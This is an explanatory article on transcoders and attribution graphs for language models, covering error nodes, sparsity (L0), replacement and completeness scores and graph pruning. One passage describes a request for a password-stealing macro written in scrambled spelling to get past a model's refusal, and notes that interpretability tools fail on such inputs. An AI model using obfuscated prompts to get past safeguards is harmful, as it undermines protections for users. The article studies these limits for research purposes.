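# Sparsity and skip connections in transcoders: the tradeoff between readable attribution graphs and unexplained error

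## Transcoders, attribution graphs and error nodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced a particular output. Its nodes represent parts of the input, internal steps and the output, and its edges give the strength of one node's effect on another. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to describe the internal computation of neural networks in terms people can follow. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind describe a graph for the small open model Gemma-2 2B and the text "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Nodes for Texas lead to nodes that make the model more likely to output "Austin", while other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin.

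Most nodes in such a graph are features of a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to imitate one component of the language model. The imitation is never perfect, so the graph also includes error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder gets wrong. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no readable meaning.

### The residual stream and the MLP

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps roughly as follows:

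x_mid = x_pre + attention output

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both parts add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. Because this vector is a sum, a researcher can split it at any depth into the embedding plus the contributions of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

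The MLP is hard to interpret. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. They are the obvious units for an explanation, but many are polysemantic, meaning that each fires on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) adds that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to say when one is actively firing.

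Recent work has somewhat weakened the claim that neurons are hard to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how easily one can tell a unit's activating examples apart from those of other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from a neuron's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from its whole range. The paper also found that, in 13 open transcoders, close to half of the active features in late layers line up with a single neuron. The claim therefore holds best for early layers and weak activations.

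### What a transcoder computes

Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, take the activations at one point in a model and re-express those same activations as a sum of a few features. This helps with what the model represents at that point, but it leaves the MLP where it was. An autoencoder feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, and as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, following it through an MLP may mean keeping track of all of those neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder goes around the problem. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y, using a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at once:

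a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each entry of a is the activation of one feature. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one output vector per active feature, scaled by that feature's activation, to give the reconstruction ŷ. Each feature therefore has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it does. Researchers label a feature mostly by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can also multiply its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For a feature in the first MLP of GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" scored highest, and concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames.

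Training has two aims, and the loss function adds them together:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature activations, and the coefficient λ sets how much the error can grow in return for fewer active features. Other designs replace the penalty or the ReLU, but all of them have to trade error against sparsity.

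Two measures describe where a transcoder falls on this tradeoff. The first, L0, is the average number of active features per token. Some papers count it for one layer and others over all layers, so their values aren't directly comparable. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with 32,768 features per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They set L0 to 360 over all layers, out of about 1.2 million features, which averages ten active features per layer.

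The other number is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. For one layer it is

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

where E is the average over tokens and ȳ is the average MLP output. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 is no better than answering with the average output every time, and a bad enough substitute can score above 1. Papers usually report the mean over layers, which can hide a good deal. Zhuo and colleagues report a mean of about 27% for their best method at an L0 of 360. In a comparison run that gave every layer exactly ten features, the FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last. They also leave out tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them the first token of a sequence, both in training and when they measure FVU.

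The transcoder in the equations above is a per-layer transcoder, or PLT: its features write only to the output of the MLP that it imitates. In a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, a feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ then draws on features from all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

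*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs in their present form, builds its graphs with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) rather than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next layer. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 write directly to the later layers, which collapses the chain. For a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of PLTs. Skip transcoders, which need fewer parameters than a CLT, add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output.

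### Building the graph for one prompt

To find out why a model predicted a certain next token, a researcher first runs it on the prompt with trained transcoders in place of the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model, and it is only a rough copy of the original. With their largest CLT, trained on an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases, on a test set that excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Small errors at one layer change the input to the next, and they compound.

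The next step removes the two nonlinearities that the transcoders do not replace, attention patterns and normalisation. An attention pattern is a set of weights for how much each earlier token contributes to the current one, and it depends nonlinearly on the residual stream. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the stream itself. The researcher records the pattern and the divisor during the run on the original model, then treats them as constants. With the pattern fixed, an attention head only multiplies vectors by a fixed matrix and moves them from one token to another.

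Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", but nothing that represents the match between the two "Aunt"s, which presumably drew attention to that token.

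Then comes the correction. At every layer and every token position of the prompt, the researcher subtracts the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output,

error = y − ŷ

and adds the difference back in as a constant vector. Ameisen and colleagues call the corrected version the local replacement model. On this one prompt its activations and logits match those of the original exactly. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts it, the error nodes "absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture". The match holds by construction, whatever the quality of the transcoder. A transcoder that always returned zero would pass the same check, with the whole of every MLP output sitting in the error nodes.

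What remains is linear except for each feature's own activation function, so the researcher can work out exactly how much every node contributes to every later one. For a source feature s and a target t, the edge is the source's activation times a fixed weight:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

When two PLT features are on the same token with no attention in between, the weight w is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that this weight does not depend on the prompt, although the activation does. In general, w is a sum over all the linear routes from source to target, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For a CLT feature, the sum also includes the decoder vectors for the layers in between. One backward pass gives all the incoming edges of a target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applied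 the method to the Qwen-3 models, reports that a graph capped at 7,500 feature nodes takes seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion one.

The finished graph has four types of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position;
- error nodes, one for each layer and token position;
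- output nodes, for the most likely next tokens.

Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes, and they end at feature and output nodes. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the activation function, so the graph splits each feature's activity into contributions from named sources. The biggest CLT for the 18-layer model averages 88 active features per token over all layers, so a prompt of twenty tokens would give about 1,760 feature nodes, plus 340 error nodes (one per token for each of the model's 17 MLPs). According to Ameisen and colleagues, even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune a graph before reading it, removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

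### Where the tracing stops

Suppose a feature late in the model has an input of 6. An earlier feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 supplies 2 of this, the embedding of a prompt token supplies 1, and an error node in a middle layer supplies the remaining 3. The reader can look at the earlier feature's label and follow its incoming edges back to the prompt. The error node has no incoming edges to follow, because the graph treats its vector as a constant. The vector did have causes, since the original MLP computed its output from the residual stream, but the graph doesn't show them. The reader also can't label the error node by collecting texts that activate it, as one would for a feature, because its vector is specific to this prompt. Half of the late feature's input is therefore unexplained.

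*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that removing the residual stream error nodes from sparse autoencoder circuits severely disrupts the model, so the readable part of these circuits depends on the error nodes.

Error nodes do more damage on some prompts than on others. Ameisen and colleagues say they identified interesting mechanisms in all of their published examples despite the error nodes, but they also describe a case where the method fails. A user asks the model for an office macro that steals passwords and scrambles the spelling of the request: "TAhT SEaRChEs fOS AND EtEIaFTxLRS pASWORdS". The model refuses, and features related to refusal are active where its answer begins. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, and the path back from the refusal breaks off there. The graph therefore doesn't show whether the model deciphered the words and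 recognised a harmful request, or whether the odd spelling alone triggered the refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues do not find this surprising, because scrambled text is far from the ordinary text on which transcoders train, so the reconstruction is likely to be poor. This matters for safety because people who try to get around a model's refusals write unusual prompts on purpose. Error nodes also cause problems on ordinary inputs. Lindsey and colleagues write that "in many cases" error nodes are too prevalent and block the tracing of important circuits, and Hanna and colleagues warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when a large share of the flow starts at error nodes. Replacement and completeness scores measure that share.

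Letting more features be active (a higher L0) generally lowers FVU and leaves less of the computation in error nodes. But each extra active feature adds a node, with its own edges, that someone has to read and label, so the graph can become too large for a person to read.

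## How graph size and error-node share are measured

FVU is an average over a large body of text, so it doesn't show how much error nodes contribute to a particular graph. An error vector's effect on the output also depends on whether later features respond to its direction, so a small error can matter more than a large one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute scores from the graph itself, tracing influence backwards from the output to find the share that starts at error nodes.

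### From edge weights to influence

Edge weights can be positive or negative, so the calculation takes their absolute values and divides each one by the total for its target node. Suppose a feature f2 receives +3.0 from another feature f1, −1.5 from an error node r1 and +0.5 from the embedding e of a prompt token. The absolute values add up to 5.0, so f2 gets 0.6 of its input from f1, 0.3 from r1 and 0.1 from e. Repeating this for every node that has inputs produces a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source, and each row sums to 1.

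Let the graph have just one more feature-to-feature step and one output. Feature f1 gets all its input from e, and the output gets half of its input from f2:

| Target | from e | from f1 | from f2 | from r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| f2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 |
| output | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last row holds only direct effects. Feature f1 also affects the output by way of f2, and the strength of that path is the product of its two edges, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Multiplying A by itself adds up all the paths that have two edges, A³ adds up those that have three, and so on. The influence matrix B is the total:

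B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series stops by itself, because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones and no path can go on forever. For the output of the small graph, the sum looks like this:

| Paths to the output with | e | f1 | f2 | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one edge | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| two edges | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| three edges | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
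| Total influence | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The influence of a node is the chance that a random walk passes through it when the walk starts at the output and moves backwards. At each node, the walk picks one of the sources with the probabilities in A. It passes through f2 50% of the time and ends at r1 35% of the time.

If a graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average those nodes' rows of B, weighting each row by its output's probability. To test whether influence predicts a feature's effect on the model, they switched off each feature on 20 prompts and measured how far the output probabilities moved. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

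### The replacement score and the completeness score

Only embeddings and error nodes lack incoming edges, so every backward walk ends at one or the other, and their influences on the output add up to 1. The replacement score is the embeddings' part of that total. In the example it is 0.65, and the error-node share is the remaining 0.35. That share includes 0.20 that reaches the output directly from r1 and 0.15 that goes through f2, so counting only the output's direct inputs would understate it.

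The completeness score is the fraction of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that have more influence on the output. Feature f1 has no error input and scores 1.0, and feature f2 scores 0.7. Both have an influence of 0.5, so their weighted average is 0.85.

That figure leaves out the output node, which also has inputs. The formula that Zhuo and colleagues print includes it, with a weight of one. The output gets 0.8 of its input from nodes other than r1, so the average becomes

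(0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.825

A difference of 0.025 is about twice the range of completeness scores among the four transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues compare, which run from 0.889 to 0.902. Comparing completeness scores from two papers therefore requires knowing that both averaged over the same nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit", and the random walk shows where the credit comes from. The replacement score is the fraction of whole walks that never land on an error node. Completeness, with the output included, is the fraction of single steps that don't land on one. A walk stops as soon as it reaches an error node, so it can take at most one bad step, however many good ones came before. This gives a simple relation between the two scores:

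completeness = 1 − error-node share / average number of steps in a walk

In the example the average walk has 2.0 steps, and 1 − 0.35/2.0 is again 0.825. For the same share of influence from errors, completeness is higher when paths are longer. In a chain of ten steps where every node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.90. The replacement score is only 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so about two thirds of the influence on the output comes from errors.

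Real graphs show the same gap. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, compared with 0.80 and 0.61 for a CLT. The replacement score is more relevant for tracing an answer all the way back to the prompt, and the error-node share can be calculated directly from it.

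Both scores are computed on the local replacement model, so they don't measure how well the transcoders would do if they had to run the model by themselves. Ameisen and colleagues call them "softer" measures than the next-token test of the uncorrected replacement model. One kind of measure can improve while the other gets worse. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave a set of GPT-2 transcoders extra training to make the uncorrected replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence between the predictions (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) fell from 0.33 to 0.20. FVU hardly changed, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705.

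### Measures of readability

The replacement score counts every feature fully, including those nobody can interpret. For example, Ameisen and colleagues keep one feature in their "Michael Jordan" group that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the name. A transcoder could also raise its score by activating thousands of features per token, which would make its graphs useless to a human reader. The replacement score should therefore be reported with a measure of readability.

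Most papers measure graph size with L0, the average number of active features per token. It takes little compute and doesn't depend on prompt length, which makes it convenient for comparing transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for values in the low hundreds over all layers, because early trials suggested that such graphs were readable in their interface. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, averages 235. L0 has to be measured on the transcoder in the form used to build the graphs, because the training value can differ. For example, Zhuo and colleagues trained one transcoder with a budget of 360 active features per token over all layers, but it averaged only 289 when they used it after training.

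L0 counts every active feature, whether or not it matters for the output. It also counts a CLT feature that writes to thirty layers the same as a PLT feature that writes to one. The number of nodes and edges in the graph is a closer measure of how much a person has to read. The twenty-token prompt with about 1,760 feature nodes has some 1.5 million pairs of features. If the features are spread evenly over layers and tokens, then in about half of these pairs one feature comes early enough to affect the other, giving roughly 750,000 feature-to-feature edges. Doubling the prompt length would double the feature nodes and quadruple these edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

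Node counts can overstate how much work a graph takes to read, because several nodes may play the same role. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three separate features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the answer, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merge such features into "supernodes" by hand. They tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. They don't score the quality of the groupings, and leave readers to judge whether they are sensible. The published diagrams are therefore much smaller than node counts would suggest, and the counts don't include the work of grouping the nodes.

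Average path length is the average number of edges a reader has to follow from the prompt to the output. It can be computed from the powers of A. In the small example, the influence of e on the output is 0.10 through paths of one edge, 0.25 through paths of two and 0.30 through paths of three. Dividing by the total of 0.65 gives shares of 15%, 38% and 46%, so the average length is about 2.3 edges. On the Copenhagen analogy, Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for PLTs.

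This measure covers only paths that begin at a prompt token, so it excludes any path that an error node interrupts. Long paths have more places where this can happen, so errors tend to make a graph look simpler than it would be without them. Removing r1 from the example and rescaling the remaining inputs raises the average from 2.3 to 2.4. The effect is small in a graph with one error node, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to reward both short paths and few errors, because errors tend to lower the average path length.

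These numbers all measure size and don't depend on whether the features mean anything. Automated interpretability scores are meant to measure that. Researchers usually give a language model some texts on which a feature is active, then test whether it can use them to tell other activating texts from non-activating ones, which is easy when the feature has a clear theme. Ameisen and colleagues computed two scores that rely on a language model, and their CLT features improved on both as the transcoders got larger.

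These scores also have weaknesses. Hanna and colleagues call it an open question how best to evaluate interpretations of features. Ameisen and colleagues found labels written by people generally more reliable than automated ones, but people also make mistakes. When the researchers plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 two-digit addition problems, they found that they had mislabelled several features. One seemed from its example texts to represent sums ending in 5, but it actually represented only the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few subjects allow such a complete check. A score for a single feature also doesn't measure whether the graph as a whole is coherent, since the score comes from texts unrelated to the prompt under study.

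### Cancellation and the limits of the graph

The scores use the absolute values of the edges, because shares of a sum only make sense if no part is negative. As a result, two effects that cancel each other both count in full. Suppose a feature receives +3 from one error node, −3 from another and +1 from a prompt token. Together the errors contribute nothing to the feature's activation, but their share of its input is 6/7, so the feature counts as mostly unexplained. If a single node held both errors, its edge would be zero and the feature would count as fully explained. The error-node share therefore depends partly on how the graph divides the model into nodes.

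Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero (clamping). In the worked example, r1 pushes f2 down with an edge of −1.5. With that edge set to zero, f2 gets all its input from f1 and e, the only remaining error input is the 0.2 that goes straight to the output, and the replacement score rises from 0.65 to 0.80. Both scores are valid, but an error node that suppresses a feature counts as part of what needs explaining only with absolute values. Clamping hides a real influence on the feature, so absolute values seem safer for measuring how much a graph leaves out. Zhuo and colleagues use them too.

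The scores also leave out anything that has no node in the graph, such as the reasons behind the frozen attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" mostly to a feature that fires on tokens following "(B)" in the list of options. This is a legitimate path from the prompt to the output, so it raises the replacement score. But the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer by steering attention.

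Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. In Haiku, features for known people and known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question, this is partly because those features are inactive, but they don't appear in the graph and no score measures the omission.

### Comparing scores from different papers

Two papers can use the same formulas and still produce numbers that don't belong in the same table, because each averages over its own prompts. Ameisen and colleagues score graphs on 260 short sequences from the Pile, a public collection of text, and choose target tokens that are random but not trivial to predict. Lindsey and colleagues use 260 curated prompts for GPT-2. Zhuo and colleagues use 100 prompts from text similar to their training data, and they keep a prompt only if

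- the model's most likely next token is the correct one;
- that token makes up less than one in 10,000 tokens of the training text;
- it doesn't occur earlier in the prompt;
- the model gives it a probability below about 82% (they state this as a cross-entropy above 0.2).

These rules affect the scores. The third, for example, excludes prompts like the "Aunt Sally" text and the multiple-choice question, where the model can copy the answer from earlier in the prompt and a short path leads to it. Without that rule, a prompt set would probably contain more of these easy paths and score higher, even if the transcoder were no better.

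Studies also differ in which outputs they trace back from. Zhuo and colleagues use only the most likely token. The *circuit-tracer* library, as Hanna and colleagues describe it, starts by default from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. When Ameisen and colleagues asked their model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, and basketball features had negative edges to "football". A score averaged over several outputs includes the influence on "football", which a score for the top token leaves out.

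GPT-2's very large activations on the first token of a text distort the scores, so Lindsey and colleagues put an end-of-text marker before each prompt and exclude it from the attribution. Depth probably matters too, because in a deeper model a path can pass through more features, each of which may draw on errors. Zhuo and colleagues work with 36 layers and Ameisen and colleagues with 18. Pruning adds another choice, since papers count removed nodes as error. Lindsey and colleagues add a removed node's output to the error node at the same layer and token before taking absolute values, so opposing effects of removed nodes cancel.

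Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems, provided that L0 is similar. Zhuo and colleagues score all four of their transcoders on the same 100 prompts. The one with the worst FVU, 32%, still came second on replacement score, which they attribute to its having the most active features, 452 per token over all layers against 360 or fewer for the others. At an equal L0 of 360, their own method scores 0.617 and the variant with a fixed budget in each layer scores 0.577. That is a fair comparison, but they give the averages without error bars, and with 100 prompts it's hard to tell how much of the 0.04 gap would remain in a different sample.

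## The L0 target and pruning: two ways to make a graph smaller

A researcher who finds attribution graphs too large to read can train the transcoders with a lower L0 target, so that fewer features are active on every token, or keep the same transcoders and prune each graph after building it. Both methods raise the error-node share because they take some of the model's computation out of readable features. They differ in how much error each removed node adds and in whether the missing parts can be recovered.

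### Why fewer features mean more error

Suppose an MLP's output at one token is the sum of five perpendicular contributions of lengths 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Its squared length is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 31. If a transcoder has a feature for each contribution but can activate only three, it minimizes squared error by keeping the contributions of lengths 4, 3 and 2. This leaves 2 of the 31 units unexplained, or 6%. Two active features leave 6 units unexplained (19%), and one leaves 15 (48%). If the average output is zero, these percentages are FVUs. Each feature removed adds at least as much error as the one before, because the smallest contributions are dropped first.

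A single error vector contains everything the transcoder misses, and the error node's edges grow in proportion to that vector's length. FVU depends on the squared length, which makes the error look smaller. With two active features, the error vector has length √6 ≈ 2.4 and the whole output has length √31 ≈ 5.6, so the error is 44% as long as the output, although the FVU is only 19%.

The loss grows further along paths through several layers, because a backward walk from the output can end at an error node at any step. If a lower L0 raises the error nodes' share of each node's input from 10% to 12%, the chance that a four-step walk reaches the prompt drops from 66% to 60%. For an eight-step walk, it drops from 43% to 36%. Four steps is a realistic length, since the scores that Zhuo and colleagues report for their best transcoder, 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, imply an average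 walk of 3.9 steps.

Only the missing part of the explanation builds up in this way. The numerical error doesn't, because the graph corrects it at every layer.

Long chains of similar features are especially vulnerable to a low L0 target, because the trace cannot continue past a missing feature. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking". The per-layer graph for the Copenhagen analogy has a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. If a low L0 gave each of them an independent 5% chance of being left out, the chain would break about 30% of the time, compared with 5% for a cross-layer transcoder that does the same job with a single feature in layer 1. The same L0 target is therefore likely to do more damage to a PLT graph than to a CLT graph.

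### How quickly error falls as L0 rises

The cleanest measurement comes from the November 2026 paper by Zhuo and colleagues. They trained a series of CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base that differed only in k, the average number of active features per layer, which ranged from 5 to 20. Over the model's 36 layers, that is an L0 of 180 to 720. The results followed a power law:

FVU ∝ k^(−0.13)

Doubling k multiplies FVU by 2^(−0.13) ≈ 0.91, a relative cut of about 9%. The CLT with k = 10 has an FVU of 27.1%. A curve with this exponent through that point gives 29.6% at k = 5 and 24.7% at k = 20, so quadrupling k lowers FVU by about five percentage points. An eleventh feature per layer lowers FVU by about a third of a point and a twenty-first by about a sixth, but each adds 36 nodes to the graph for every token of the prompt.

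Halving FVU would take 2^(1/0.13) ≈ 207 times as many active features, if the law held that far. From k = 10, that means about 2,070 features per layer and 74,500 over all layers, or 1.5 million feature nodes for a twenty-token prompt. The estimate is rough because exponents that round to 0.13 give factors from 170 to 256. It also extrapolates from a fit over a fourfold range to a 200-fold one, so it is best read as an illustration of how flat the curve is. Raising L0 does little to reduce error within the range where a person could still read the graph.

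The effect on the graph's error nodes could be even weaker. If the length of the error vector scales with the square root of FVU, doubling k shortens it by only about 4%. But extra active features also add readable paths through which influence can flow. Zhuo and colleagues measured FVU in these runs but did not fit a law for the replacement score.

Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score are highly correlated among transcoders of the same type, on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The relationship differs between types, so lowering FVU by switching types may not improve the replacement score by the same amount. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) use reconstruction error as a stand-in for the replacement score in *CLT-Forge*, their software library for training CLTs. They also tried optimising the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and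 noisy.

A wider dictionary lowers error without adding active features. In a second series of runs, Zhuo and colleagues held k at 10 and varied the number of features per layer, m, from 8,192 to 32,768. They found FVU ∝ m^(−0.16), so doubling the width cuts FVU by about 11%. If this law and the one for k still hold when both k and m change, which these runs did not test, halving k and making the dictionary about 1.8 times as wide would keep FVU the same. The graph would have half as many feature nodes, but the wider dictionary would take more memory and training time.

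Widening a transcoder can also make its graphs harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew. A wide dictionary can therefore give a graph with fewer active features but narrower labels, which makes it harder to see what two prompts have in common.

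### Where existing transcoders sit

The CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues built in 2025 are still a common reference point. The table shows the largest CLT for each of their two models and the Qwen3 CLT from Zhuo and colleagues. The last column is L0 multiplied by twenty tokens.

| Model | Features in the CLT | L0 over all layers | FVU | Feature nodes, 20-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | 1,760 |
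| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | 4,700 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% | 7,200 |

Each row describes a different language model, so these figures don't form a single tradeoff curve. Haiku's CLT has three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and activates 2.7 times as many per token, yet its error is almost twice as large, probably because Haiku does more with each token. Ameisen and colleagues say that Haiku's features are often richer and more abstract than the small model's. An L0 target that works for one model is therefore a poor basis for choosing another's.

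Both of their CLTs reached these values through scaling. For the 18-layer model, they kept the sparsity penalty constant while scaling from 300,000 to 10 million features, and error fell at a roughly fixed L0. On Haiku, the same approach made L0 rise with size, so they raised the penalty as the CLT grew, and both error and L0 fell. They also trained the larger CLTs for longer, so the improvement reflects both size and training length.

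Even for the best of these values, the square root gives a typical error about a third as long as the MLP output in the 18-layer model and nearly half as long in Haiku.

CLTs with similar FVUs can also produce graphs with very different replacement scores. Draye and colleagues report that CLTs trained with their library on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain 70–80% of the variance, an FVU of 20–30%, with replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness scores around 0.95. The Qwen3 CLT has an FVU in the same range but a replacement score of 0.617. The prompts and models differ, so the gap is weak evidence about which CLT is better, but it is a good reason not to infer an error-node share from FVU alone.

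### Pruning a finished graph

Pruning starts from a complete graph and removes whatever has little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues do it in two passes, first over nodes and then over edges:

1. Calculate every node's influence on the output, over paths of all lengths.
2. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down until their influences add up to 80% of the total. Remove the rest.
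3. Normalise the smaller graph again and recalculate the influences. Give each edge a score, which is its normalised weight times the influence of the node it points to.
4. Keep the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to 98% of the total.

These settings typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, although the exact factors depend on prompt length. The graph for the twenty-token prompt on the 18-layer model would shrink from 1,760 feature nodes and roughly 750,000 edges between them to something like 180 nodes and 1,500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary and set them by hand to keep important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

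The computation needed to build a full graph grows in proportion to the number of active features, and for long prompts most of the result would be discarded. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also use a version that starts at the output, estimates which nodes matter most, computes incoming edges only for those, and stops at a set number of nodes. While it runs, nodes it has not yet explored count as error.

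Pruned nodes also count as error in the scores. Otherwise anyone could get a perfect replacement score by deleting nearly everything. In the small graph from the previous section, the output gets half of its input from feature f2, and the replacement score is 0.65. If a researcher prunes f2, that half becomes error. Only the 0.1 from the prompt token e and the 0.2 from feature f1 still lead back to the prompt, so the score drops to 0.30.

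Pruning f1 lowers the score more, to 0.15, because f2 then gets only a tenth of its input from the prompt. The two features have the same influence on the output, 0.5, so step 2 ranks them equally. But f1 gets all its input from the prompt, while f2 gets 0.3 of its input from an error node. In general, removing one node lowers the replacement score by the node's influence times the fraction of its input that can be traced to the prompt. Ranking by influence alone ignores that fraction, so it can keep a node whose input comes directly from an error node and remove one whose input comes from the prompt.

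The measured loss from pruning also depends on how a study counts the removed nodes. Lindsey and colleagues merge them into error nodes, which lets opposing effects cancel. In the example, f1 pushes f2 up by 3.0 and the error node r1 pushes it down by 1.5. If f1 and r1 shared a layer and token, the merged error node would push f2 up by 1.5, and errors would make up 75% of f2's input. Counting f1 and r1 separately would raise that share to 90%.

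Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of the node threshold on one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Completeness lost per ten nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
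| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.043 |

The first cut, from 236 nodes to 137, removes 42% of the graph and lowers completeness by only 0.04. Going from 55 nodes to 27 removes about half of the graph and lowers completeness by 0.12, which is about ten times as much per node removed, as one would expect if a few nodes carry most of the influence.

The numbers come from a single short prompt, and they are completeness scores, which are higher than replacement scores for the same graph. If the average backward walk through the 55-node graph takes two steps, a completeness of 0.70 means a replacement score of only 0.40. A reader who wants to trace the answer back to the prompt may find that the default graph already explains rather little.

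### Combining a training target with pruning

Lowering the L0 target and pruning both shrink the graph, so the practical question is how much to rely on each. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 in their Neuronpedia study. They took CLTs with the same design but different training sparsities, pruned each one's graphs at a range of thresholds, and compared replacement scores at the same final L0.

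A denser transcoder with some pruning scored better than a very sparse transcoder with no pruning, but relying too heavily on pruning lowered scores. The recommended training L0 is about 5 to 10 times the L0 wanted after pruning. For a final graph with twenty features per token, that means training at an L0 of 100 to 200, counted over all layers.

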